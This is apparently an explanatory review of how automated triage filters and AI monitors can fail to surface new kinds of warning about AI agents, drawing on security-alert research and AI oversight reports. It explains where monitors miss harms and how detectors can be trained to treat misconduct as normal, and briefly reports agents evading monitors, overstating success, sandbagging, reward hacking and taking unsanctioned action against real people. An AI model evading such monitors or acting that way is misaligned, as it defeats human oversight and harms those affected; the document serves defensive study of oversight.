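# Do automated triage filters hide new kinds of warning from the people who oversee AI?

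## What a triage filter does and how a warning can be lost in it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to run code, edit files, search the web and send messages. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Companies that use agents at scale collect far more transcripts than their staff can read, so they use a *triage filter*, a model or rule that decides which items reach a human reviewer and in what order. Computer security teams have used such filters for much longer than AI companies have, and much of the evidence on how they fail comes from that field.

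Engineers build these filters from examples of known harm, thresholds tuned on those examples, and written instructions that list what to look for. None of these account for a harm that nobody has seen before, so the filter may give it a low score. The people who oversee AI agents could then see many cases of familiar harm but few of new kinds.

Overseers cannot avoid the need for a filter by reading every transcript themselves. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, it scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A team reading 200 transcripts a day would need about 126 years to read the flagged ones alone. Even a single incident can produce too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit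 AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a group of agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR gave most of the reading to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and warned that those models might have made errors it had not caught.

### From an agent's action to a reviewer's decision

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies. A *monitor*, itself an AI model, reads transcripts after the agents have acted and flags suspicious ones. Later filters may discard some of these. Human reviewers examine the rest, judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute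 (AISI), reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. It reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out as it works), or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alarm can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. Triage determines which alarms reach human reviewers.

To *escalate* an item is to pass it on for examination, and to *close* it is to stop handling it without examination. A *buried warning* is a true sign of trouble that the system recorded but then closed, ranked too low for anyone to read, or sent to someone who did not act.

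An invented case illustrates where a warning can be lost. An agent assigned to speed up a test suite leaves notes in a shared cache, and agents in later runs find them and follow them as instructions. Each step looks ordinary, and nobody has yet thought to put this behaviour on a monitor's list.

The monitor may never read the run. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's monitors for internal traffic read every extended-thinking output from common agent software, 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion of offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so those rates reflect coverage only at the time of the report. Logging can also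 fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an episode in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging. Flagged traffic reached no reviewer, and anyone who wanted to find it later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

If the monitor does read the run, a low score ends the review. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) found a form of this problem when they tested an early-stage auditing system. They ran it 220 times on 120 bundles of synthetic documents, some with planted errors. The runs with planted errors looked the same on their monitors as the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. These were known errors, so a warning need not be of a new kind to score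 low.

A high score also does not guarantee that a person will read the item, because reviewers have a *review budget*, the number of items they can examine in a given time. According to ai.rud.is, a second stage at Anthropic removes false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) a week to researchers for manual review. GovAI points out that the company publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to imitate a misbehaving model, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. In the auditing test, fixed severity rules sent 243 findings labelled "critical" to people and 10,210 labelled "marginal" to automated tracking, where periodic sampling was the only human check. If the cache notes were labelled "marginal" under such rules, a person would see them only if they were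 sampled.

Warnings can also be lost when alerts are grouped. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage after filtering and ranking in which software combines related alerts into one incident. This saves a lot of reading, but a run about cache notes could be grouped with several hundred harmless alerts about cache writes, of which a reviewer opens one. Summaries carry a similar risk, since anyone who reads only the summary misses the details it leaves out. They can also help. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then summarises the summaries, and reports that reviewers can see more of both the harms it anticipated and those it did not.

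Even if the run gets through all this and becomes a ticket, the warning can still be lost. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues describe security teams with separate tiers of analysts for first triage, investigation and threat hunting. At every handover, someone has to recognise whose problem it is. An infrastructure team might clear the cache, note that the tests run normally again and close the ticket. Or the right reviewer might read the transcript and see nothing wrong. Ndichu and colleagues also report that analysts facing a steady stream of false alarms fall back on blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools provide.

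Losses along the way multiply. Write *c* for the share of serious runs that the monitor reads, *r* for the share of those that it flags, *q* for the share of flagged serious runs that reach a reader, and *d* for the share of those that the reader recognises and passes to someone who acts. The chance that a serious run leads to action is then

*c* × *r* × *q* × *d*.

If a new kind of harm is only a tenth less likely than a known kind to pass each of the four steps, it leads to action about a third less often (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). GovAI asks companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor (roughly *c*), the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review (roughly *r* × *q*) and the share of those that reviewers escalate (roughly *d*). A high figure for *r* alone leaves the other three steps unmeasured.

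### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

A hypothetical company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day. Twenty of these are serious. Fifteen of the serious runs involve kinds of harm that the filter's builders knew about, and five involve new kinds. Staff can read 200 runs a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the monitor reads every run.

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are truly harmful, here 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. *Recall* is the share of harmful runs that the monitor escalates. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs that it escalates. *Precision* is the share of escalated runs that are harmful, and it follows from the other three:

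precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

If 20 of a million runs are serious, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate escalates 18 of them. It also escalates about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless runs. The queue then holds about 10,018 runs, of which about one in 557 is serious.

The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. That gives the same base rate as the example above. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are real. Recall matters much less. At the 0.001% rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowered precision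 only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson suspected that a guard who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, though he knew of no experiments on this in computer security.

With recall fixed at 90%, the running example comes out as follows.

| False alarm rate | Harmless runs escalated per day | Precision | Serious runs read per day, if staff pick up to 200 at random from the queue |
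|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 15% | 18 (they read the whole queue) |
| 0.001% | 10 | 64% | 18 (they read the whole queue) |

Hall and Thompson tested current models as auditors at the top row's false alarm rate of 5%. The strongest model caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). They concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet feasible where someone must catch nearly every case.

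The base rate depends on what counts as serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstated success in around 2%. At that rate, a thousand times the base rate in the example, the same monitor would have a precision of about 65%. Low precision is a worse problem for grave events that are much rarer than this.

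At a 1% false alarm rate, staff can read about 2% of the queue. If they choose at random, they read a serious run roughly once every three days. If the monitor ranks every serious run above every harmless one, they read all 18 first. What staff see therefore depends on the order of the queue, and to land in the top 200, a run has to outscore about 99.98% of the harmless runs. A run that outscores 99.9% of them goes unread behind a thousand harmless ones, even though it would count as caught in a test of recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

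An overall recall figure can also hide a difference in how well a filter catches known and new kinds of warning. A filter that catches 18 out of 20 warnings might be catching about 90% of each, or all 15 of the known kinds and only 3 of the 5 new ones. If the developer measured its 90% only on known kinds, the figure is not evidence of how many of the five new ones the filter would catch.

Casually inspecting the closed runs is not much help either. Axelsson noticed that when harm is rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. In the example, even if the monitor missed all 20 serious runs, 99.998% of the closed runs would be harmless.

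### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People call an event unprecedented in at least three senses, and a filter can handle one well and another badly.

In the running example, a *new kind* of harm is one whose type is absent from the filter's training examples, thresholds and instructions. The same harm may already be known in another company or industry.

An event can also be new in the sense that it is rare compared with normal activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test on 28 July 2026. The team investigated and found that some of the agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Noticing an unusual flow of data doesn't require a list of harms. Axelsson describes anomaly detectors, which treat anything unusual as suspect, and contrasts them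 with signature detectors, which look for patterns of misconduct that someone has written down in advance. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch attacks that are new to the system, but they can do so only if the attack looks unusual, and a patient attacker can gradually train such a detector to treat misconduct as normal.

The third sense is administrative, meaning that the reporting form has no category for the event. Even if a monitor gives a run a very high score, the ticket may end up under "other" because the form's named categories are phishing, malware and lost laptops.

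A warning can easily be new in one of these senses and not in another. Overstated success turned up in around one in fifty of Zhang's sessions, so it is not rare, but it would be a new kind to a monitor whose instructions mention only sabotage. A textbook break-in may be the first of its type on a network and still match a signature that the filter has held for years. The cache notes from the earlier example are new to the filter and have no category on the form, but the activity itself looks routine, so a detector for unusual activity would not help with them.

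### The question to put to the evidence

Is a warning of a new kind less likely to be read than an equally severe warning of a known kind, given the same review budget?

Both conditions matter. If new kinds of event tend to be milder, a filter that ranks them lower is working correctly. The budget matters because any gap shrinks as people read more and disappears if they read everything.

A filter with a gap of this sort would still be no worse than having none. If staff picked 200 of the million runs at random, they would see one of the new kinds about once in a thousand days, so a filter that surfaced just one of the five each day would do far better, even while favouring familiar harms. But random reading eventually turns up every kind of event, and a fixed ranking may not. If a filter ranks a kind of harm 500th every day, staff will not read about it as long as nobody changes the filter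 or the budget.

Held-out tests give the most direct evidence on the question. Researchers exclude one kind of harm from all fitting, then measure the filter on it. Theory helps explain the results. Records of filters in use, studies of human reviewers and case reports from AI laboratories provide evidence on whether the same losses occur in working pipelines, where nobody holds severity or budget constant.

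## Why a filter fitted to past cases may score a new kind low

Whether a triage filter flags a new kind of harm depends on how it scores an item that resembles nothing in its training data. There are several theoretical reasons to expect filters fitted to past cases to score such an item low, though in theory some other designs would score it high.

### A fitted filter weighs only the signs that mattered before

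Suppose engineers fit a filter to past runs using two signs. Sign *a* is 1 if the agent used credentials it did not need, and 0 otherwise. Sign *b* is 1 if the agent switched off a log. They use logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted signs and turns the sum into a probability. The sum is the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds), and in this case the fitted formula is

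log-odds = −5 + 4*a* + 4*b*, with probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

A run with both signs has log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.27 for a run with one sign and 0.0067 for a run with neither.

The agent that left notes in a shared cache for later runs to follow shows neither sign, so its run also gets 0.0067. Every harmless run without the two signs gets the same score, so the ranking does not separate the agent's run from those.

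A third sign, *c*, for leaving instructions that later runs will read, would distinguish the run, but it raises the run's score only if fitting gives *c* a positive weight. Logistic regression adjusts each weight in proportion to a sum over the training runs of (label − predicted probability) × the value of the sign. If *c* was 0 in every past run, every term is zero and the weight stays at its starting value, normally zero. If *c* appeared only in harmless runs, because agents used to leave innocent notes, every nonzero term is negative and fitting pushes the weight below zero. With a weight of −2, the run with the cache notes has log-odds of −7 and a probability of 0.0009, so it ranks below the harmless runs that left no notes.

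Neural networks build their own signs, usually called features, but their last layer can also mute the signs that a case is new. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Training leaves many of these weights close to zero, since each class has to ignore features that matter only to other classes. An image of an unknown kind can have quite different features from the training images, but the near-zero weights mute the difference. For one class, familiar images had an average score of 8.96, and unfamiliar images that the network put in the same class averaged 8.14. A measure that also used the muted features separated the two groups more clearly (0.65 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the network had computed features that showed the images were strange,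 but its output score discarded most of that information.

Rabinowitz and colleagues build on the "familiarity hypothesis" that networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features and overlook new ones. When a classifier of many objects finds no familiar features, it can at least give every class a lower score, which hints that something is wrong. A harm filter usually has only two answers, so it answers "harmless" when an item shows no familiar sign of harm.

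### Labels spread into space that nobody sampled

Most tests of classifiers are closed, meaning that every kind of item in the test also appeared in training. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), formalised the open version, in which the test also contains kinds that were absent from training and the classifier must be able to answer "unknown". They measure how open a problem is with the formula

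openness = 1 − √(2 × training kinds / (test kinds + target kinds)),

where the target kinds are those the classifier has to identify. A filter that must identify the ten kinds it trained on faces an openness of 0 if it meets only those ten. If it meets 30 kinds, openness is 29%. Scheirer and colleagues expect the figure to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained real problem, because the number of kinds keeps growing.

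A linear classifier draws a boundary between the classes it knows and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it is from any training example. In their illustration, a boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds leaves a raccoon on the dogs' side. They define *open space risk* as the share of the region given a label that lies far from the training examples, and they propose minimising it together with the errors on the training data, so that no label extends without limit. They were concerned that the label of interest, "dog", would spread too far, whereas in triage the danger is that "harmless" will. In the filter with signs *a* and *b*, "harmless" covers every run that shows neither sign, whatever else the agent did.

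A classifier can also become very confident, without good reason, about cases far from its training data. Suppose past runs wrote between 0 and 20 notes to the cache, and the fitted weight on the number of notes was −0.01. Within that range, the weight shifts the log-odds by at most 0.2. For a run that writes 1,000 notes, the shift is −10, and the probability of harm drops to 0.0000003. With a weight of +0.01, which would have fit the past runs almost equally well, the probability would be 0.99.

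Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input *x*, the confidence of a ReLU network, a common design, in some class approaches 100% as *x* is scaled up. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. The scaled input *αx* eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, so the gap between the class scores grows in proportion to *α*. Hein and colleagues note that neither rescaling the outputs nor adding an option to reject uncertain items fixes this, because the network's confidence is high. A radial basis function network does not have this flaw. Its scores depend on distance from the training examples, so it returns nearly equal probabilities for all classes when an input is far from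 all of them.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It applies even less directly to a language model that reads transcripts, since text comes from a fixed vocabulary and such models are not built only from linear pieces. The theorem also does not specify which class gets the high confidence, so a strange item could end up at the top of the queue as easily as at the bottom. Overconfidence therefore makes a filter unreliable on new kinds of warning, but does not make it consistently score them low.

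### An item without evidence keeps the base rate

Bad weights are not the only problem. Even an ideal filter, with every probability correct, would have to follow Bayes' rule:

odds of harm given the item = odds of harm at the base rate × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing such an item among harmful runs, divided by the chance of seeing it among harmless ones. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the item's probability of harm stays at the base rate, which is 0.002% for the company with 20 serious runs in a million. The ratio would have to be about 50,000 for the item to be as likely harmful as harmless.

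Probabilities from balanced tests can obscure how low this is. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested filters for web attacks and expressed their probabilities as if attacks and harmless requests were equally common. They point out that when one request in a thousand is an attack, a probability of 0.9 on this scale means about a 0.9% chance of an attack. At the hypothetical company's base rate, it would mean about 0.02%.

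An item without evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, which ranks it above most harmless runs, because most carry some evidence that they are harmless and so have ratios below 1. But reviewers at the company read only 200 runs a day, and only a large ratio guarantees a place among them. The average likelihood ratio across all harmless runs cannot exceed 1, so at most one harmless run in 5,000 can have a ratio of 5,000 or more. In a million runs, then, no more than about 200 harmless ones can rank level with or ahead of an item with that ratio. The same reasoning sets no limit on how many can rank level with or ahead of an item with a ratio of 1.

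Some scores are lower than a lack of evidence would justify. Kisielewicz and colleagues define a *confident miss* as an attack that gets a probability below 0.05 on the balanced scale, or a likelihood ratio below 1/19. An ideal filter would give 0.5 on that scale to an item with no evidence either way. A confident miss therefore means that the filter has counted something about the attack as evidence that it was harmless, as happened with the cache notes because of the weight of −2.

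Recalibration can produce such misses. Operators often convert a filter's raw scores into probabilities using a map fitted to known cases. If harmless runs mostly score below 0.2 and known harms score above 0.9, almost everything that scored 0.3 or less was harmless, so the map turns 0.3 into a probability of harm near zero. A new harm that scores 0.3 is then confidently labelled harmless, even though its raw score is higher than that of nearly every harmless run. Kisielewicz and colleagues observed this pattern in detectors they had trained on known attacks, and two other recalibration methods did not remove it.

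### A low probability leads to a closed item

An operator who wants to keep total costs down should escalate an item when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (cost of a review),

where *p* is the item's probability of harm. The rule amounts to a threshold on *p*, equal to the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. If a review costs $50 and a miss costs $5,000, the threshold is 1%.

The run with the cache notes scores 0.67%, so its expected loss appears to be $33.50 and the rule closes it. Suppose one in five runs that leave such notes actually leads to harm. The expected loss is then $1,000, twenty times the cost of reading the transcript. The rule is sound, but the score it multiplies by the cost of a miss is 30 times too small.

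Raising the cost assigned to a miss does not solve the problem. At $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the run goes to a reviewer, but so does every harmless run that shows neither sign, because they all score the same 0.67%. If those runs made up most of a day's million, reviewing them would cost up to $50 million. The cost assigned to a miss may also be too low if it comes from severity rules that list only known consequences.

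A team with a fixed review budget reads the highest-scoring items until time runs out, so it needs to trust only the order of the scores, not the probabilities themselves. Kisielewicz and colleagues note that recalibrating the scores changes none of these decisions as long as the order stays the same. One of their detectors escalated some attacks that it had given a probability below 0.05, because nearly all the harmless requests scored even lower. Underestimating *p* for a new kind hides it from a team using a fixed threshold whenever the estimate falls below that threshold, but hides it from a team using a fixed budget only if enough harmless items score higher.

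### Closed items come back as training data

Closed items pose a problem when teams retrain their filters, because nobody has checked whether those items were harmful. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, formalised this problem using judges' bail decisions as an example. Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 work in medicine on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

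De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, state the problem in symbols. Let *X* be the information available to the model about a case, *Y* the true outcome, and *D* = 1 the decision that makes the outcome observable. The goal is to learn P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of harm given that information. Training on observed outcomes instead gives P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the same chance among only the cases that somebody chose to examine.

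Suppose 100 events of a new kind occur, all harmful. The filter escalates 10, which reviewers confirm, and closes the other 90. The effect of retraining depends on how the team records those 90.

| What the team does with the 90 closed events | What the training data show | Harm rate that retraining learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them as harmless | 10 harmful out of 100 | 10% |
| Leaves them unlabelled and trains only on examined events | 10 harmful out of 10 | 100% |

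Whether retraining corrects a learned rate of 10% depends on the threshold for escalation. If the threshold is 1%, the retrained filter escalates the next 100 events, reviewers confirm them, and the learned rate rises to 110 out of 200, or 55%. If the threshold is 20%, the filter closes the next 100 events and the team stores them as harmless too. These false labels lower the learned rate to 5%, and another 100 lower it to 3.3%, so the filter keeps closing events of this kind.

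*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers data in which only some positives are labelled. It defines the propensity *e*(*x*) as the chance that a truly positive item with features *x* gets a label. In the example, *e* is 0.1, so the share of events labelled "harmful" is 0.1 × 100% = 10%. Dividing that share by *e* would recover the true rate, but *e* here is the filter's own recall on the new kind, which the team does not know. If the filter closed all 100 events, *e* would be zero and no correction could work. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise point out that standard methods for biased samples assume every type of case has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. For a type that never appears, a model can only extrapolate from other types.

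The missing labels also make the filter look better in tests than it is. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as evaluating a system on data that the existing decision system produced. In the example, reviewers know of 10 harmful events and the filter escalated all 10, so its recall on confirmed harm is 100%, although its true recall is 10%.

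Leaving closed items unlabelled biases the training data, because examined items are more likely to be harmful than the rest. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which describes a triage system for security alerts, reports the size of this bias in two sets of alerts with analysts' feedback. Correcting for how analysts chose which alerts to examine lowered the share of malicious alerts from 1.4% to 0.15% in one set and from 3.1% to 1.2% in the other. A filter trained on the raw labels would overestimate the risk of harm and might send reviewers far more than they could read. Teams therefore have a practical reason to label the unexamined items "harmless".

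As a compromise, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating "no" as the true label for types of case that people almost never choose to investigate (less than 5% of the time in their experiments). They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The method made little difference on the real data. In a partly simulated version, built so that people were right about the cases they almost never investigated, a model trained only on investigated calls gave those safe cases risk scores that were too high, and the added labels lowered the scores. The method assumes that people who agree are right. Reviewers may agree to dismiss a new kind of harm because none of them has seen it before, and the method would then add their shared mistake to the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared misconceptions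 to future work.

Security teams use past decisions as labels. *REFINE* (2026), a system for triaging alerts inside companies, learns from analysts' choices to escalate or dismiss, without separate checks of what happened. In *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma studied about 610,000 alerts at Sandia National Laboratories and assumed that analysts had labelled all of them correctly. Their simplest rule gives each alert the label of the previous alert on the same subject. Because promoted alerts come in bursts, the rule caught 94% of the alerts that analysts had promoted for further attention, but it always missed the first alert of a burst. It also needs an analyst to label every alert, since it would repeat "closed" forever if it copied only its own output. When analysts labelled every second alert and the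 rule filled in the others, it caught 97%, because the analysts had an even chance of seeing the start of each burst. These bursts were not new kinds of attack, but the remedy would apply to those too, since analysts examined alerts that the rule would have closed.

Such errors can enter before any feedback starts. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines datasets for detecting malware in computer memory whose creators labelled examples harmless without checking them. In one dataset, an indicator of injected code fired on half of the supposedly harmless examples. If some of those contain real attacks, fitting will push the weights on the attacks' signs below zero, as happened to *c*. Ndichu and colleagues warn of "suppression drift" when teams feed outcomes back into their filters without an auditable process. Reward training can have a related effect. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen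 Detection and Response* (2026), it taught a model to close more alerts and did not generalise.

### Designs that should score a new kind high

An ideal filter could set aside some probability for harms that nobody has described. Suppose its builders expect a quarter of all serious runs to be of unknown kinds. They have no idea what these will look like, so they divide all activity into 1,000 types and spread the unknown harm evenly over them, giving each type a share of 1/1,000. For a type that shows no known sign of harm, the likelihood ratio is then

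0.25 × (1/1,000) / (the type's share of harmless runs).

A routine type that makes up 1% of harmless runs gets a ratio of 0.025, so its probability of harm is below the base rate. A type found in only one harmless run in 100 million gets a ratio of 25,000. If 20 runs in a million are serious, that type's probability of harm is about one in three, which puts it at the top of the queue.

The filter is now an anomaly detector. Because nothing is known about the new harm, the score depends entirely on how rare the activity is among harmless runs. Unfamiliarity therefore raises the score, rather than lowering it as in the filter with signs *a* and *b*. Such a detector would miss the cache notes if writing to a cache is routine, because the run would fall into a common type and get the ratio of 0.025. The builders could define narrower types, such as cache entries that contain instructions, but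 they would need some reason to choose that distinction.

Modern anomaly detectors measure rarity with features from a pretrained network, which may not capture what is new about an item. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new features. It proposes adding to the anomaly score a measure of how much of an observation the familiar features leave unexplained.

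Rarity is also a poor guide to harm when harmless activity keeps changing. If a software update gives 1% of the company's agents a new tool, a perfect detector of unfamiliar runs flags 10,000 harmless runs that day along with the five serious runs of new kinds. Reviewers who pick 200 of these at random have about a one in ten chance of finding one of the five. That is about a hundred times better than picking from all million runs, but it leaves no review budget for known harms.

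An operator can instead use a pretrained language model as a *zero-shot model*, which answers a written question about an item without any training on the operator's own examples. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked such models whether a web request tried to attack, exploit, probe or abuse an application. A question like that doesn't have to list the kinds of attack. In the earlier formula, the model may already have a useful weight on sign *c*, because its training text described planted instructions.

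If an operator uses its own data only to recalibrate a model's scores and to set a threshold from harmless items, leaving one kind of attack out of those data cannot change the order of the scores or the threshold. The model therefore escalates the same items whether or not the operator has seen that kind before. In experiments by Kisielewicz and colleagues, the two strongest zero-shot models escalated nearly every attack of each withheld kind, while detectors trained on the other kinds missed many attacks of one withheld kind.

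The advantage depends on the model's training data. The attacks in those experiments were public, and developers do not fully document what they train on, so the models may have been trained on them. Such tests show how a model handles harms that are new to the operator. Harms that are new to the world are harder, because the model has to work out from the content of the run that something is wrong. The advantage can also disappear when an operator trains the model on the operator's past cases, since the model then becomes a fitted filter. This happened to one of the zero-shot models after Kisielewicz and colleagues trained it on known attacks.

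### Limits on learning to spot the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can, in general, learn to recognise anything unfamiliar from familiar data alone. In their setting, the learner trains only on familiar data and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar items. They call the task learnable for a given set of situations if some algorithm, in every one of them, gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate as the training data grow.

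The simplest obstacle is overlap, as when the same cache entry can come from an ordinary run or from a new kind of sabotage. Any fixed answer for that entry is sometimes wrong, and which answer is better depends on how common the sabotage is. A learner that sees only ordinary runs can't find that out, however many it sees. Fang and colleagues proved that whenever the set includes all possible situations, overlap makes the task unlearnable for any family of classifiers that can give both answers. They also proved that the task can be unlearnable without overlap. In that case, fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

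The impossibility results have counterparts for filters that rank items instead of sorting them into two groups. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to ranking. They measured success by the chance that a random familiar item and a random unfamiliar one end up in the right order, which doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar items are. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

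These theorems cover the worst case over very broad sets of situations, and detectors of unfamiliar data often do well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked which extra assumptions would explain this success. They confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough, even under a weaker definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on how much data the learner may need. But if every unfamiliar item lies at least some known distance from all the familiar ones, it works to treat everything within that distance of a training example as familiar and everything else as new. The errors on familiar items disappear as training examples accumulate and fill in the familiar region. Learning is also possible if either the familiar or the unfamiliar data are spread smoothly enough and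 the two do not overlap.

For triage, the distance between the harm and ordinary activity matters most. If that distance is large, a filter can in principle detect the harm without having seen an example of it. The positive results don't show that this is possible when the harm is built from ordinary steps, as with the cache notes. Distance also depends on how the filter represents a run. Two runs with the same tool-call counts may be identical under a detector that uses only those counts, but far apart under one that uses what the agent wrote.

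### Conformal prediction does not cover a new kind

Some filters come with a statistical guarantee, such as "this filter closes at most 5% of harmful items". A common way to get one is *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold using the ranks of past scores.

Suppose a filter closes any new item that scores below a threshold, set at the fifth-lowest score among 99 confirmed harmful items that played no part in training. If another harmful item arrives and is no different in kind from those 99, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks in the combined set. The filter closes it only if it is one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with *n* past items and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. The argument works for any scoring model because it uses only ranks, though a poor model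 raises more false alarms.

The guarantee does require the new item to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change the probability of what people observe. A new kind of harm breaks this condition. Suppose all 99 past items show at least one of the signs *a* and *b*, and the lowest score among them is 0.27. Every event of a new kind that shows neither sign scores 0.0067, so the filter closes all of them. The guarantee still holds for known harms, but it no longer applies to these new events. How badly the filter fails depends on the model that produces the scores. In experiments by Kisielewicz and colleagues, a rule with a permitted miss rate of 5% closed 65% of one withheld kind of attack when it used a trained detector's scores, and about 2% when it used a zero-shot model's scores.

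Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all harmful items. A filter could close every event of one kind and still meet the guarantee if that kind makes up less than 5% of the total and the filter catches everything else.

Conformal rules can include some protection against unfamiliar items. The version that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested sets one threshold from past attacks and another from past harmless requests. When the two groups of scores are far apart, a new request can score too low for a typical attack but too high for a typical harmless request, and the rule escalates it. But the rule still closes a new kind of attack if it scores like an ordinary harmless request.

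### Which conditions predict burial

The direction of the effect depends on how the new kind looks and on how the team built the filter.

| The new kind of harm | Filter fitted to past cases | Anomaly detector | Zero-shot model with a broad question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares signs with known harms | High score | High only if the activity is rare | High score |
| Shows no known sign and looks very unusual | Usually low; unpredictable far from the training data | High score | High if the text reveals the harm |
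| Shows no known sign and looks routine | Low score | Low score | Depends on whether the model can infer the harm |
| Resembles activity that the team stored as harmless | Lowest score | Low score | Unaffected unless the team trains the model on those records |

A filter is most likely to hide a new kind of warning when a team fits it to past cases, labels closed items as harmless and retrains on them. A fixed probability threshold makes this worse if the team calibrated the probabilities only on known harms. A new kind is most likely to reach a reviewer if it shares signs with old kinds, or if part of the pipeline scores items without using the team's past cases.

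Novelty alone therefore does not predict a low score, because the effect depends on the type of filter. If engineers leave one kind of attack out of a fitted filter's training data, the filter should rank that attack lower than it otherwise would. A zero-shot model's ranking should not change, and an anomaly detector should rank the attack lower the more ordinary it looks.

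## Experiments that withhold one kind of attack from a filter

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested the predictions for fitted filters and zero-shot models by withholding one kind of web attack at a time. They compared the same attacks under the same review budget, so differences in severity or workload can't explain a gap.

### How the test works

The experiment imitates a two-tier pipeline. A fast model reads every request sent to a website and can close it, raise an alarm at once, or escalate it to a slow tier, which might be a large language model or a person. Each fast model is allowed to escalate a fixed share of harmless requests, usually 5%, so its threshold is the score that this share of past harmless requests exceeded. It escalates every request that scores higher.

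The harmless traffic came from a public recording of people using 692 real websites to sign up, search and fill shopping carts. After filtering, 388,691 requests remained. The attacks came from a public collection in seven families:

- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers
- path traversal, which asks for files outside the folder a site is meant to serve
- command execution, which runs commands on the server
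- SQL injection, which slips instructions into a database query
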